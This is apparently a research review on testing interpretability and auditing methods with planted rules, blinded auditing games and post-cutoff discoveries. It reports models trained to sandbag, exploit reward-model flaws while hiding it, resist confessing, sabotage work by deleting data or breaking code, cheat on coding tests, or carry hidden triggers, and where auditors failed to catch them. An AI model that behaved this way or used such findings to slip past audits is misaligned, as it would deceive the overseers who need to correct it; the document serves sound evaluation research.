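When the investigator is a language model, it may also have read the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain the components of circuits from six published analyses. Its explanations often matched the published ones. But when the researchers simply asked Claude about the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, it listed the components and their layer numbers from memory. On another task, it guessed something close to the published explanation without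 running any experiments. Memory can't explain all the matches, because the agent did much worse when shuffled data made up more than 70% of its experimental results. Smaller amounts made little difference, which could mean that the agent remembered the answer or that it could still see the pattern.

Drawing a new rule at random for each model solves these problems. An investigator can't have memorised a rule that did not exist before the test, and a method tuned to one rule has no advantage on the next. With enough models, the effects of luck average out.

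### Hidden functions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt at this. It is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions that a program generated by combining simple parts. Some work on numbers or strings, and others respond to words related to a concept, such as road transport. Many have a hidden exception. For example, one function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The investigator can run a function on any input but can't see its code.

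GPT-4, the strongest of the four language models tested, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often captured a function's general behaviour but missed the exception. It also started with common words like "apple" and "car", which are uninformative about a function that responds only to arachnids. When it received ten example words to start with, two of them relevant, its score on concept functions rose from 0.56 to 0.89.

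The scores also depended on how the answers were judged. GPT-4's code exactly reproduced a string function in only 23% of cases, but its verbal descriptions of the same functions scored 82% on a test where another model used the description to pick the right example out of three. Guessing would score about 33% on that test.

FIND allows only black-box access, so it can't show whether looking inside a model helps.

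### Random rules inside a language model

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted random rules in 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B. Each model answers yes or no about a case described by ten named fields, five binary and five numeric. In one scenario, the model recommends whether to buy a car based on fields such as colour, price and year. The other two scenarios are about choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.

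Each rule is a decision tree with a depth of 1 to 4, where depth is the number of fields the tree tests. A depth-1 rule might be "yes if the car is from 2010 or earlier". A depth-2 rule might be "yes if the car is cheap and new, or expensive and used". The program that generates the rules picks the fields at random and keeps the share of yes answers between 40% and 60%.

The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different wordings. They kept a model only if it followed its rule in more than 95% of new cases in a wording it had not seen. They also controlled what the models learned to say about their decisions.

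- In the first condition, the model trained only on yes-or-no answers.
- In the second, it also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight = Low, logging = Off and risk > 70".
- In the third, it learned to give the right answer with a false reason. The reason came from another random tree that shared no fields with the true one.

The investigator, GPT-5.1, receives ten random cases with the studied model's answers, plus the output of at most one method applied to the same ten cases. It writes a rule from this information, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other cases. Accuracy is the share of those 90 cases on which the rule's answer matches the studied model's. A second score, field F1, compares the fields named in the rule with the fields that matter.

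### The elicitation confounder

Zhong and colleagues added the three conditions because of what they call the elicitation confounder. If a model reveals its rule when prompted, a white-box method that also finds the rule may add nothing. The models with hidden instructions had this problem, since prefilling beat every white-box method.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box method can add. Let *D* be the queries with their answers, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the output of the white-box method, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's answer to it. If Acc\* is the best accuracy that any investigator could reach with the given information, then

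0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

Here *I* is the conditional mutual information in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It measures how much *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*.

The proof starts with an ideal investigator, who always gives the more likely answer. If she assigns probability *η* to yes, she is right with probability ½ + |*η* − ½|. Seeing *W* changes *η*, and her accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of this change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then gives a limit on that average based on the amount of information in *W*.

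Suppose she puts the chance of a yes at 60%, and a white-box tool would move this to 90% half the time and to 30% the other half. Her accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%, because she would be right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. The gain is 0.20 and the average change in *η* is 0.30. The tool provides about 0.205 nats of information, so the bound is 0.32.

If the explanation already determines the answer, *I* is zero and no white-box method can improve on the explanation. But the bound applies only to ideal investigators, because a real one may also benefit from a tool that helps her make better use of evidence she already had.

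### How quickly queries rule out the alternatives

The number of queries also matters. In a simplified case, the investigator knows that the answer depends on one of ten yes-or-no fields, each equally likely to be yes or no. There are 20 possible rules, because each field can count for or against. The first query always rules out the negation of the true rule, which leaves 18 rivals based on the other nine fields.

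On a random query, a rival gives the same answer as the true rule half the time. It therefore survives *k* queries with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the expected number of surviving rivals is

18 × 2⁻ᵏ.

After three queries, the expected number of rival rules left is 2.25. An investigator who picks one of the remaining rules at random will be right about 38% of the time, so a tool that pointed to the correct field would help a lot. After ten queries, the expected number is 0.02 and no rival is left in 98% of cases, so the tool would add almost nothing.

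Pando's rules are harder because they involve numeric thresholds and up to four fields. A depth-4 tree has 16 endpoints, so ten queries can't reach them all. Still, the white-box advantage also shrank here as the number of queries grew. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the best white-box method raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points with three queries and about 4 to 5 points with ten.

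### Results

The table shows the average accuracy in percent for each condition, and field F1 for models trained without explanations. The gradient method measures how strongly a small change in each field would affect the model's preference for yes over no. Relevance patching calculates similar scores but traces the effect back through the network differently. Circuit tracing draws a graph of the features that lead from the input to the answer. To get an explanation, the researchers prefilled the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because".

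| Extra information for the investigator | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
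| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them gave the highest accuracy. Otherwise, relevance patching did best. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any condition, and circuit tracing may have done slight harm in two of them.

Relevance patching raised field F1 by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7, because knowing which fields matter is not enough to predict the answers. At depth 4, about 81% of the fields the investigator named with patching were correct, but it missed more than half of the fields that mattered. Accuracy at that depth was only 61%, compared with 57% from the queries alone.

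A test with one model would not have revealed these differences. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 points for averages over 240 models, which implies that accuracy on single models has a standard deviation of almost 20 points. Some of this variation comes from the investigator. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran the investigator with relevance patching five times on the same depth-3 model. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and it reported a different rule nearly every time.

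Another comparison weakens the case for relevance patching. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that generates 200,000 random trees, keeps those that agree with the ten queries, and predicts each new case by a vote among them. Without access to the model's internals, the program reached 77.1% for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones. Relevance patching reached 78.7% on the latter, so better reasoning about the queries could account for nearly all of its lead there. The program had an unfair advantage, because its designers knew that every rule was a tree and GPT-5.1 was not told this. The field scores are stronger evidence that relevance patching extracts information from the model, since the program's F1 was only 68.0 for models without explanations.

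### Models that explain themselves without training

The first condition may not completely prevent models from explaining themselves. Asking these models for a reason raised accuracy by 1.4 points and field F1 by 4.1, although gains this small could be due to chance. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports a clearer effect in GPT-4o. After fine-tuning had given the model new preferences, its reported attribute weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices, compared with 0.10 for the original model's reports. A tester therefore has to check what a model will reveal, even if nobody trained it to explain its decisions.

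Where Pando's models do stay silent, the training may have damaged them. Wang and colleagues found that 80 of the models trained without explanations scored about 14% lower than the original Gemma on a test of ordinary conversation. When they retrained the models on the same rules with a method that rewards the right answer over the wrong one, the gap fell to about 6%. In one example, the released model gave no reason for its decision, but the retrained version did. If a model is silent because training damaged it, it is a poor stand-in for a capable model that withholds an explanation.

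### What the tools were reading

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues calculated how strongly each tool's output pointed to each of the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car models. For the logit lens they used the score of the field's name, and for SAEs they used the activity of features whose descriptions mention the field.

They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on the field, its value, and whether the field was part of the rule. A tool that always gave price a score of 10 and colour a score of 2 would reveal nothing about the rule, because its scores would vary only by field. Each column of the table gives the percentage of variation that a factor adds to the factors before it.

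| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3 | 2 | 56 |
| Gradient | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Logit lens | 47 | 0 | 2 |
| SAE, most active features | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| SAE, features ranked by activity and rarity | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The logit lens and two of the SAE methods mostly reflected which field the text was about. With one of these SAE methods, feature descriptions mentioned a car's condition about 123 times per query when condition was part of the rule and 110 times when it was not. They never mentioned colour. An investigator would learn from these descriptions that the text was about a car.

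In a further analysis of all ten fields, relevance patching separated the fields in the rule from the others with an average AUROC of 0.90. SAEs averaged about 0.50, which is chance. The analysis counted only SAE features whose descriptions named a field, so the features could still have contained information about the rule.

Both successful methods rely on gradients. As with the gradients that recovered causal graphs, someone who can't see inside the model could learn much the same by changing one field at a time and watching the answer. Zhong and colleagues produced their answer key for the fields this way, replacing each field's value 10,000 times and counting the field as relevant if the answer changed in more than 1% of cases. Pando's investigators had only ten random queries, so they could not do this. The results therefore show that looking inside a model can help when queries are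 scarce. A scientist who has the network on her own computer can usually run as many inputs as she likes, and wouldn't need its internals to find rules this simple.

### An automated search for better methods

Random rules also make it safer to optimise a method, because the result can be tested on rules that were not used to develop it. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours improving the investigator. It tried 78 variants at a cost of about $600. It first tested them on only four models, but switched to 40 after finding that the same code could score 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in the next.

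The final version combined relevance patching with the model's own explanation, a list of simple candidate rules, and instructions to start simple and check the rule against every example. Compared with relevance patching alone, it raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.7% on the car models and from 79.2% to 80.6% in the other two scenarios. Most of these gains were within the margin of error, but the gains of 3 to 5 points in field F1 were more robust.

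The agent discarded more than 45 other ideas, including ones based on SAE features, attention and probes, and found no new source of information inside the models. Zhong and colleagues conclude that larger gains may require substantially new methods. Several changes that did help, such as the candidate rules, improve reasoning about the queries and would probably help a black-box investigator too.

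### Limits of the test

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small model, artificial rules and clearly labelled fields, whereas real behaviour may depend on features that the input never names. Their investigators could not choose their own queries, and the accuracy score depends on both a tool's quality and GPT-5.1's ability to use it. They add that success here wouldn't guarantee success on harder tasks, but they find it worrying that most tools failed even under these favourable conditions.

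The random rules are also simpler than their depth suggests. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 20 depth-2 rules they checked depended on just one field. This happens because a depth-2 tree has four endpoints that each cover about a quarter of the cases, so two of them must be yes to keep the answers balanced. In two of the six ways to choose these endpoints, the second test makes no difference. In two more, the first test makes no difference if both branches use the same threshold for the second. A tester who wants to compare depths should therefore measure how many fields each rule depends on. The field scores in Pando avoid this problem because their answer key includes only fields that affect the answer.

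Randomising the rule still leaves the family of rules fixed. The voting program did well because its designers knew that every answer would be a shallow tree over ten named fields, and developers can tune other methods to that family too.

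## Blinding the investigators

Drawing the rule at random doesn't help if the people who drew it also search for it. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 20,000 features, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resembling any given rule. About 20 features will resemble the planted rule by chance. An investigator who knows the rule can pick the best of these and report a success, while one who doesn't has to choose among thousands of other patterns that look just as convincing. In a blinded test, the investigators learn the rule only after handing in their findings.

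### How to run a blinded test

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a carefully blinded test. A "red team" of three or four people built five language models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they performed worse on a test than they could. A "blue team" of the same size had to find out which models were sandbagging.

1. **Separate the builders from the investigators.** The blue team was not allowed to know how the red team had trained the models, and members had to disclose anything they learned by accident. A practice game had checked for leaks.
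2. **Fix the scoring beforehand.** To win, the blue team had to give both sandbagging models a probability of at least 90% and the other three at most 50%. A referee also had to find its evidence clear enough.
3. **Include models with nothing planted.** The three benign models were there to catch false alarms. One overused double negatives and another switched languages while reasoning, so the blue team couldn't win just by noticing that someone had fine-tuned a model.
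4. **Vary the access.** The blue team first had 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, and then 80 hours in which it could also train the models. Using a separate team for each kind of access would be cleaner, because a team that continues keeps its earlier suspicions.
5. **Record the failures.** Taylor and colleagues published all the blue team's probabilities, including the wrong ones.

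The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would average two and a half. In the first phase it gave all three benign models a probability of sandbagging above 90%, and the only model it was confident about deploying was a sandbagger. Some other methods looked promising after the answers were revealed, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with them.

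### Casper's two hidden rules

In 2023 Stephen Casper of MIT complained that interpretability researchers mostly studied models and tasks they had picked themselves. He trained two small networks on secret rules and challenged others to recover them. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, which he published later, gives the rules and his assessment of the winning entries, both by Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn.

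The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper had chosen one image, a "1", and measured each image's distance from it by adding up the differences between their pixels. Images very close to it or very far from it were in class 1, and the rest were in class 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* (2023), studied a layer of 200 neurons. They found 48 that responded to images resembling the chosen "1", 31 that responded to images resembling its negative, and 121 that did nothing. They concluded that an image is in class 1 if its similarity to the chosen image is either high or low. This is nearly Casper's rule in different words. If *x* is a pixel of an image, between 0 and 1, and *c* is the matching pixel of the chosen image, either 0 or 1, then

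sum of |*x* − *c*| = (number of pixels where *c* = 1) − 2 × sum of *x*(*c* − ½).

The left side is Casper's distance, and the last sum is the solvers' measure of similarity. Real digits contain some grey pixels, so the two rules don't match exactly. The solvers' rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, while a rule that always answered 1 would have agreed on about half. To test their account of the mechanism, the solvers replaced each neuron's activation with its value on another image that should have had the same effect. This left 93% to 94% of the network's answers unchanged.

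The blinding was weak because Casper had published the chosen image as a hint. One person used it to find the rule just by playing with the model, and Casper regrets providing it. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it, but they did use the image to interpret the neurons, so we can't be sure.

The second network was a transformer that took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. Casper's rule combined several inequalities involving squares and square roots with a remainder after division by 8. He trained the network on half of the pairs, and it got 97% of the other half right.

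Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had more or less learned two look-up tables. Each table gives a score to every possible first number and every possible second number. For each table, the network adds the scores of the two numbers it is given, and it answers 1 if both totals exceed a threshold. This description reproduced 91.5% of the network's answers. The tables don't contain Casper's formula, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could practically recover it, because the network had memorised its training examples and filled in the gaps between them.

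This shows a weakness in testing a network only on randomly chosen new cases, as in the three-digit example. Neighbouring pairs of numbers usually had the same answer under Casper's rule, so a network could score 97% without learning the rule. Holding back a whole region of the inputs from training would be a stricter test.

Casper had asked for the rule itself, but he declared the second challenge solved "with an asterisk" because the explanation of the mechanism was so thorough. As a test of knowledge extraction, the result should count as a failure, though the solvers' method was probably not at fault. Casper drew a similar lesson for microscope AI, that even an excellent understanding of a model's mechanism "may not transfer to useful domain knowledge". If he had decided in advance to score the rule and the mechanism separately, the scores would have recorded both results.

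Each solution took the pair about 24 working hours. Several other people told Casper they got stuck, but he doesn't say how many tried, so the success rate is unknown.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others ran an auditing game with a language model that had a hidden objective. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. The language model in the game had learned to exploit flaws in such reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide this. Four teams investigated it without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

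An AI agent can investigate the same model repeatedly, starting afresh each time, which people can't do once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the model to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%.

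Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. The data search is less relevant to knowledge extraction, because the training data included documents that described the reward models' flaws outright. Bricken and colleagues also caution that they used the same game to develop the agent and to test it. The people improving the agent were therefore not blind, although the agent was.

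Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from Llama 3.3. They tried two black-box methods from the original game, which had the model write the user's next message or continue a third-person text about the assistant. These methods had revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original game, but almost never did in the replication.

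The researchers then examined the 20 SAE features that were most active at the start of the model's replies. One of them was also active wherever the model exploited a flaw, for example when it wrote a needless decimal or recommended a film. They recognised its importance because they knew the flaws. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so a blind team might well have overlooked it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an auditing game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped. The SAE in the original game had an advantage because it had been trained on the documents about the flaws.

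### An AI agent and 56 models

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so *AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

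The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Tool | Success |
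|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with prompts from the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

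The three best tools were all black-box, and they helped only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts. They worked best on models trained on synthetic documents. Having the model continue plain text revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on those models, probably because they had learned to write such documents. On the models trained with conversations and the stronger secrecy method, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

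White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by almost 4 points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

Some tools didn't help the agent even though the researchers found good evidence when they checked the tools' output directly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

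The agent often didn't use a tool it had been given. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. Tools could also distract it. After reading Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

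Even with relevant evidence, the agent could fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The agent saw SAE features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

The SAE did help in one case, where a model was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with SAE features, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. However, this was one of 12 models the researchers had used to tune their tools, so they did not develop the SAE tool blind to it.

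The success rates don't include false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Some of the agent's failures may also have occurred because the model didn't reliably show its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. The agent's results come from the Llama versions, which may show their behaviours more reliably.

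### Models with nothing planted

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, measured false alarms. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two benign versions also received extra training, but none that taught sabotage. Petri tested all five by inventing scenarios and scoring the models' behaviour. A researcher who reviews Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

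He got all five right, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being a saboteur and each benign model a probability below 50%. Someone guessing by coin flip would get all five right about 3% of the time. But two benign models are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms, since an auditor who wrongly accuses half of benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

The automated audit alone exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations usually flagged the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence did not stand out in the overall summary or the average scores. The benign models also misbehaved in some conversations, which made the averages hard to tell apart. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

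The task was much easier than the sandbagging game, because nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide or tried to make the benign models look suspicious. Treutlein and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to overt sabotage.

Models with no planted behaviour can also falsely confess to one. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained a model on answers from an ordinary Llama and pressed it to name its hidden goal. They compared its answers with each of the 14 AuditBench behaviours. For 12 of them, at most 1.5% of answers counted as a confession, but for self-promotion and for seeking an emotional bond with users, up to 16.5% did. The model often made up a goal about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. Without this control, a tester might have counted such answers as discoveries.

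### What the investigators still know

Blinded investigators usually know that there is something to find. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three 671-billion-parameter language models as a puzzle and told entrants that each model had a hidden trigger that would make it behave very differently. Entrants received the full weights, access to the activations and a smaller warm-up model. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (2026), by an entrant, gives the official results. About 15 people solved the warm-up, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two.

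Yet *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026), another entrant's write-up, lists all three large models as solved. The entrant's early searches were for a password or other secret code, because computer security contests usually hide one. Investigators who are certain that something is there have little reason to stop before they find something that looks like it, and any large model has plenty of odd behaviour to find.

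The certainty also makes a method look more reliable than it is. Suppose a method reports a planted structure in 80% of the models that have one and in 30% of those that don't. If a share *b* of the models have one, then

share of reports that are correct = 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.3(1 − *b*)).

When every model has a planted structure, every report of one is correct. When half the models have one, 73% of such reports are correct, and when one in ten has one, only 23% are. A scientist examining a network for unknown regularities may well be in the last situation.

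TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting hidden triggers, reduces this problem by testing on both clean and altered models. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the teams submit detection software and the testers run it on models the teams never see. But *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) notes that almost half of the models in each set have a trigger. The teams can learn this proportion from the training set they receive and adjust their software to it.

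A tester can also reveal too much in the instructions, as in the secret-word tests, where the investigator knew what kind of secret to look for. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether models cheat on impossible coding tasks. When they gave the AI auditor records of the model's behaviour on a related benchmark, the cheating scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Most of the increase remained when the auditor received only the abstract of the benchmark's paper. The effect disappeared when they framed the task differently, so it is hard to predict which details will matter.

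Investigators also get a clue if they have access to the model from before the planting, because they can compare the two versions. This is called model diffing. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a white-box form of it clearly beat earlier methods on AuditBench's document-trained models but barely helped with those trained on conversations. A scientist studying a protein model can't make this comparison, because they have no version of the model that lacks only the unknown regularity.

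An AI investigator may also know the list of possible answers. Prasanna and colleagues used an auditor whose training data ended before AuditBench came out, and they allowed it to conclude that nothing was hidden. Testers of knowledge extraction can do the same and include networks with no rule to find. For the three-digit records, the tester could train some networks on random yes-or-no answers and count any rule an investigator reports for them as a false alarm.

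## Using discoveries made after a model's training cutoff

The surest way to keep an answer from an investigator is to ask for something nobody has discovered yet. A tester can approximate this by using a model whose training data end on a certain date, called its cutoff. The investigator tries to extract a finding from the model, and the tester scores it against what scientists established after the cutoff, which serves as retrospective ground truth. Nobody has to plant knowledge in the model, so it can be large and trained on ordinary data, like the models from which people hope to extract knowledge.

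However, the tester can no longer confirm that the model has learned the structure. If the search fails, the method may be at fault, or the data from before the cutoff may not have supported the discovery. The investigators also still need to be blinded, because people today already know these discoveries.

### Predicting new thermoelectric materials

The best precedent is *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019). The team collected about 3.3 million abstracts from 1922 to 2018 and trained Word2vec on the 1.5 million that dealt with inorganic materials. Word2vec is a small network that learns to predict which words occur near a given word. In the process it learns a list of 200 numbers for each word, called an embedding, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. For example,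 the five materials with embeddings closest to that of LiCoO₂, a battery material, were all battery materials too.

The researchers then looked for thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. They considered only materials that had never shared an abstract with "thermoelectric" or a related term, and ranked them by

score = (*w* · *o*) / (|*w*| |*o*|),

where *w* is the embedding of "thermoelectric" and *o* is a second embedding, which the network uses when it predicts the material as a neighbouring word. A high score means that the network expects the two to occur together, although in its training data they never did.

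For the year-by-year test, they built 18 collections of abstracts with cutoffs between 2001 and 2018, trained new embeddings on each, and listed the 50 highest-ranked materials. On average, listed materials were eight times as likely as random materials from the same collection to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. The advantage was only threefold over random materials with a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material can't have. The threefold figure is the fairer comparison because most thermoelectrics have a band gap, so a chemist would have applied that filter anyway.

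CuGaTe₂ was among the top five materials in the list based on abstracts from before 2009. Researchers first reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it was one of the best thermoelectrics known when Tshitoyan and colleagues wrote. Two others took eight or nine years to attract attention. Nobody had yet studied the remaining two, which contain expensive or toxic elements.

### Confirmed, refuted and untested

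Those last two materials may be excellent thermoelectrics, so counting them as errors would be unfair. If a share *p* of the listed materials work and scientists test a share *t* of them, whether or not they work, then

confirmed share = *p* × *t*.

If 30 of 50 listed materials work but scientists test only 20 of the 50, they will confirm about 12. That is 24% of the list, although 60% of the listed materials work.

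The year-by-year test has a different problem. It counted a material as a success if it later appeared in an abstract with a thermoelectric keyword, so it measured *t* and not *p*. The embeddings may have picked up which materials scientists would soon study, whether or not those materials turned out to be good thermoelectrics.

Other results in the paper bear on *p*. The researchers compared their ranking with existing computer calculations of the power factor, a large part of what makes a good thermoelectric. The ten highest-ranked candidates that had such calculations averaged 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The ranking also had a correlation of 0.59 with power factors measured in experiments on 83 materials, while the calculations had a correlation of 0.31. However, those measurements already existed, and the abstracts may have described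 them.

An incomplete record of the literature can lead a tester to give a model too little credit or too much. Tshitoyan and colleagues checked by hand the top 150 predictions from their full collection and found that 48 had already been studied as thermoelectrics, in papers the collection lacked. A tester who relied on the collection alone would have marked these correct predictions as unconfirmed. But if such a paper came out before the cutoff and a later abstract in the collection mentioned the same material, the tester would credit the model with forecasting something already known.

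### Predicting the results of experiments

Larger models can predict results from a description of the experiment. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". The task is to pick the original.

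The researchers did not ask the language models which version was right. They calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *P*(token | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of ½ and ⅛, the perplexity is 4. If an altered version's second token has a probability of 1/32 instead, the perplexity rises to 8, so the first version counts as the model's choice.

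The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. Counting only the answers from people who rated their expertise on an item in the top fifth raised the human score to 66.2%. The models did much worse when they received only the sentences that differed, so they must have used the background and methods too.

The obvious worry is that the models had read the papers. If they were otherwise no better than the experts but remembered some abstracts perfectly, they would have needed to remember about half of them to reach 81.4%. That is a lot, but papers often circulate as preprints before publication. Luo and colleagues made three checks:

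- They compared perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. Text that is hard to compress but unsurprising to a model has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and BrainBench did not.
- They found that the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, which had less time to leak.
- They trained a small language model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items. It still beat the human experts.

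The compression check is weak because it can't show whether a paper appeared once in a model's training data. For models with known training data, scientific articles that were in the data scored much like articles that were not. The model trained from scratch is much better evidence, because its training data could not have included the answers.

It is less clear what the models had learned. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, and concludes that language models learn patterns whether or not the text has the structure of human language. Perplexity also depends on wording. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) gives the example of the phrase "distortions-sensitive", whose average perplexity in one abstract exceeded 550,000. Researchers already know their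 result when they write the background of a neuroscience abstract, so they may emphasise whatever makes that result seem natural.

### Questions written with hindsight

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. On advances after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from several options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to propose an approach itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what scientists did. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering no.

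One question was whether, by December 2025, a certain kind of drug would be shown to strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no because such a narrow claim was unlikely to come true by then. This reasoning was sensible, but the answer was wrong because the question described a paper that had already appeared. Writing questions from successful papers fills the test with unlikely events that did happen, which penalises a forecaster who judges each event by how often such things usually happen.

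Hindsight can also make a test too easy. A multiple-choice question includes the discovery among its options, and even an open question reveals which problem turned out to be solvable. Choosing that problem may have been a large part of the scientist's work.

The results also cast doubt on a common check for leaks, which compares scores before and after the cutoff. GPT-5.4's training data could have covered the earlier advances, yet its score on multiple-choice questions was less than four percentage points higher for those advances than for later ones. If possible exposure to the answers makes so little difference, similar scores for early and late papers, as on BrainBench, don't rule out a leak. A large drop doesn't prove a leak either. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that AI agents did worse on papers published after their cutoffs, but it estimated some of the cutoff dates, and later papers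 may be harder.
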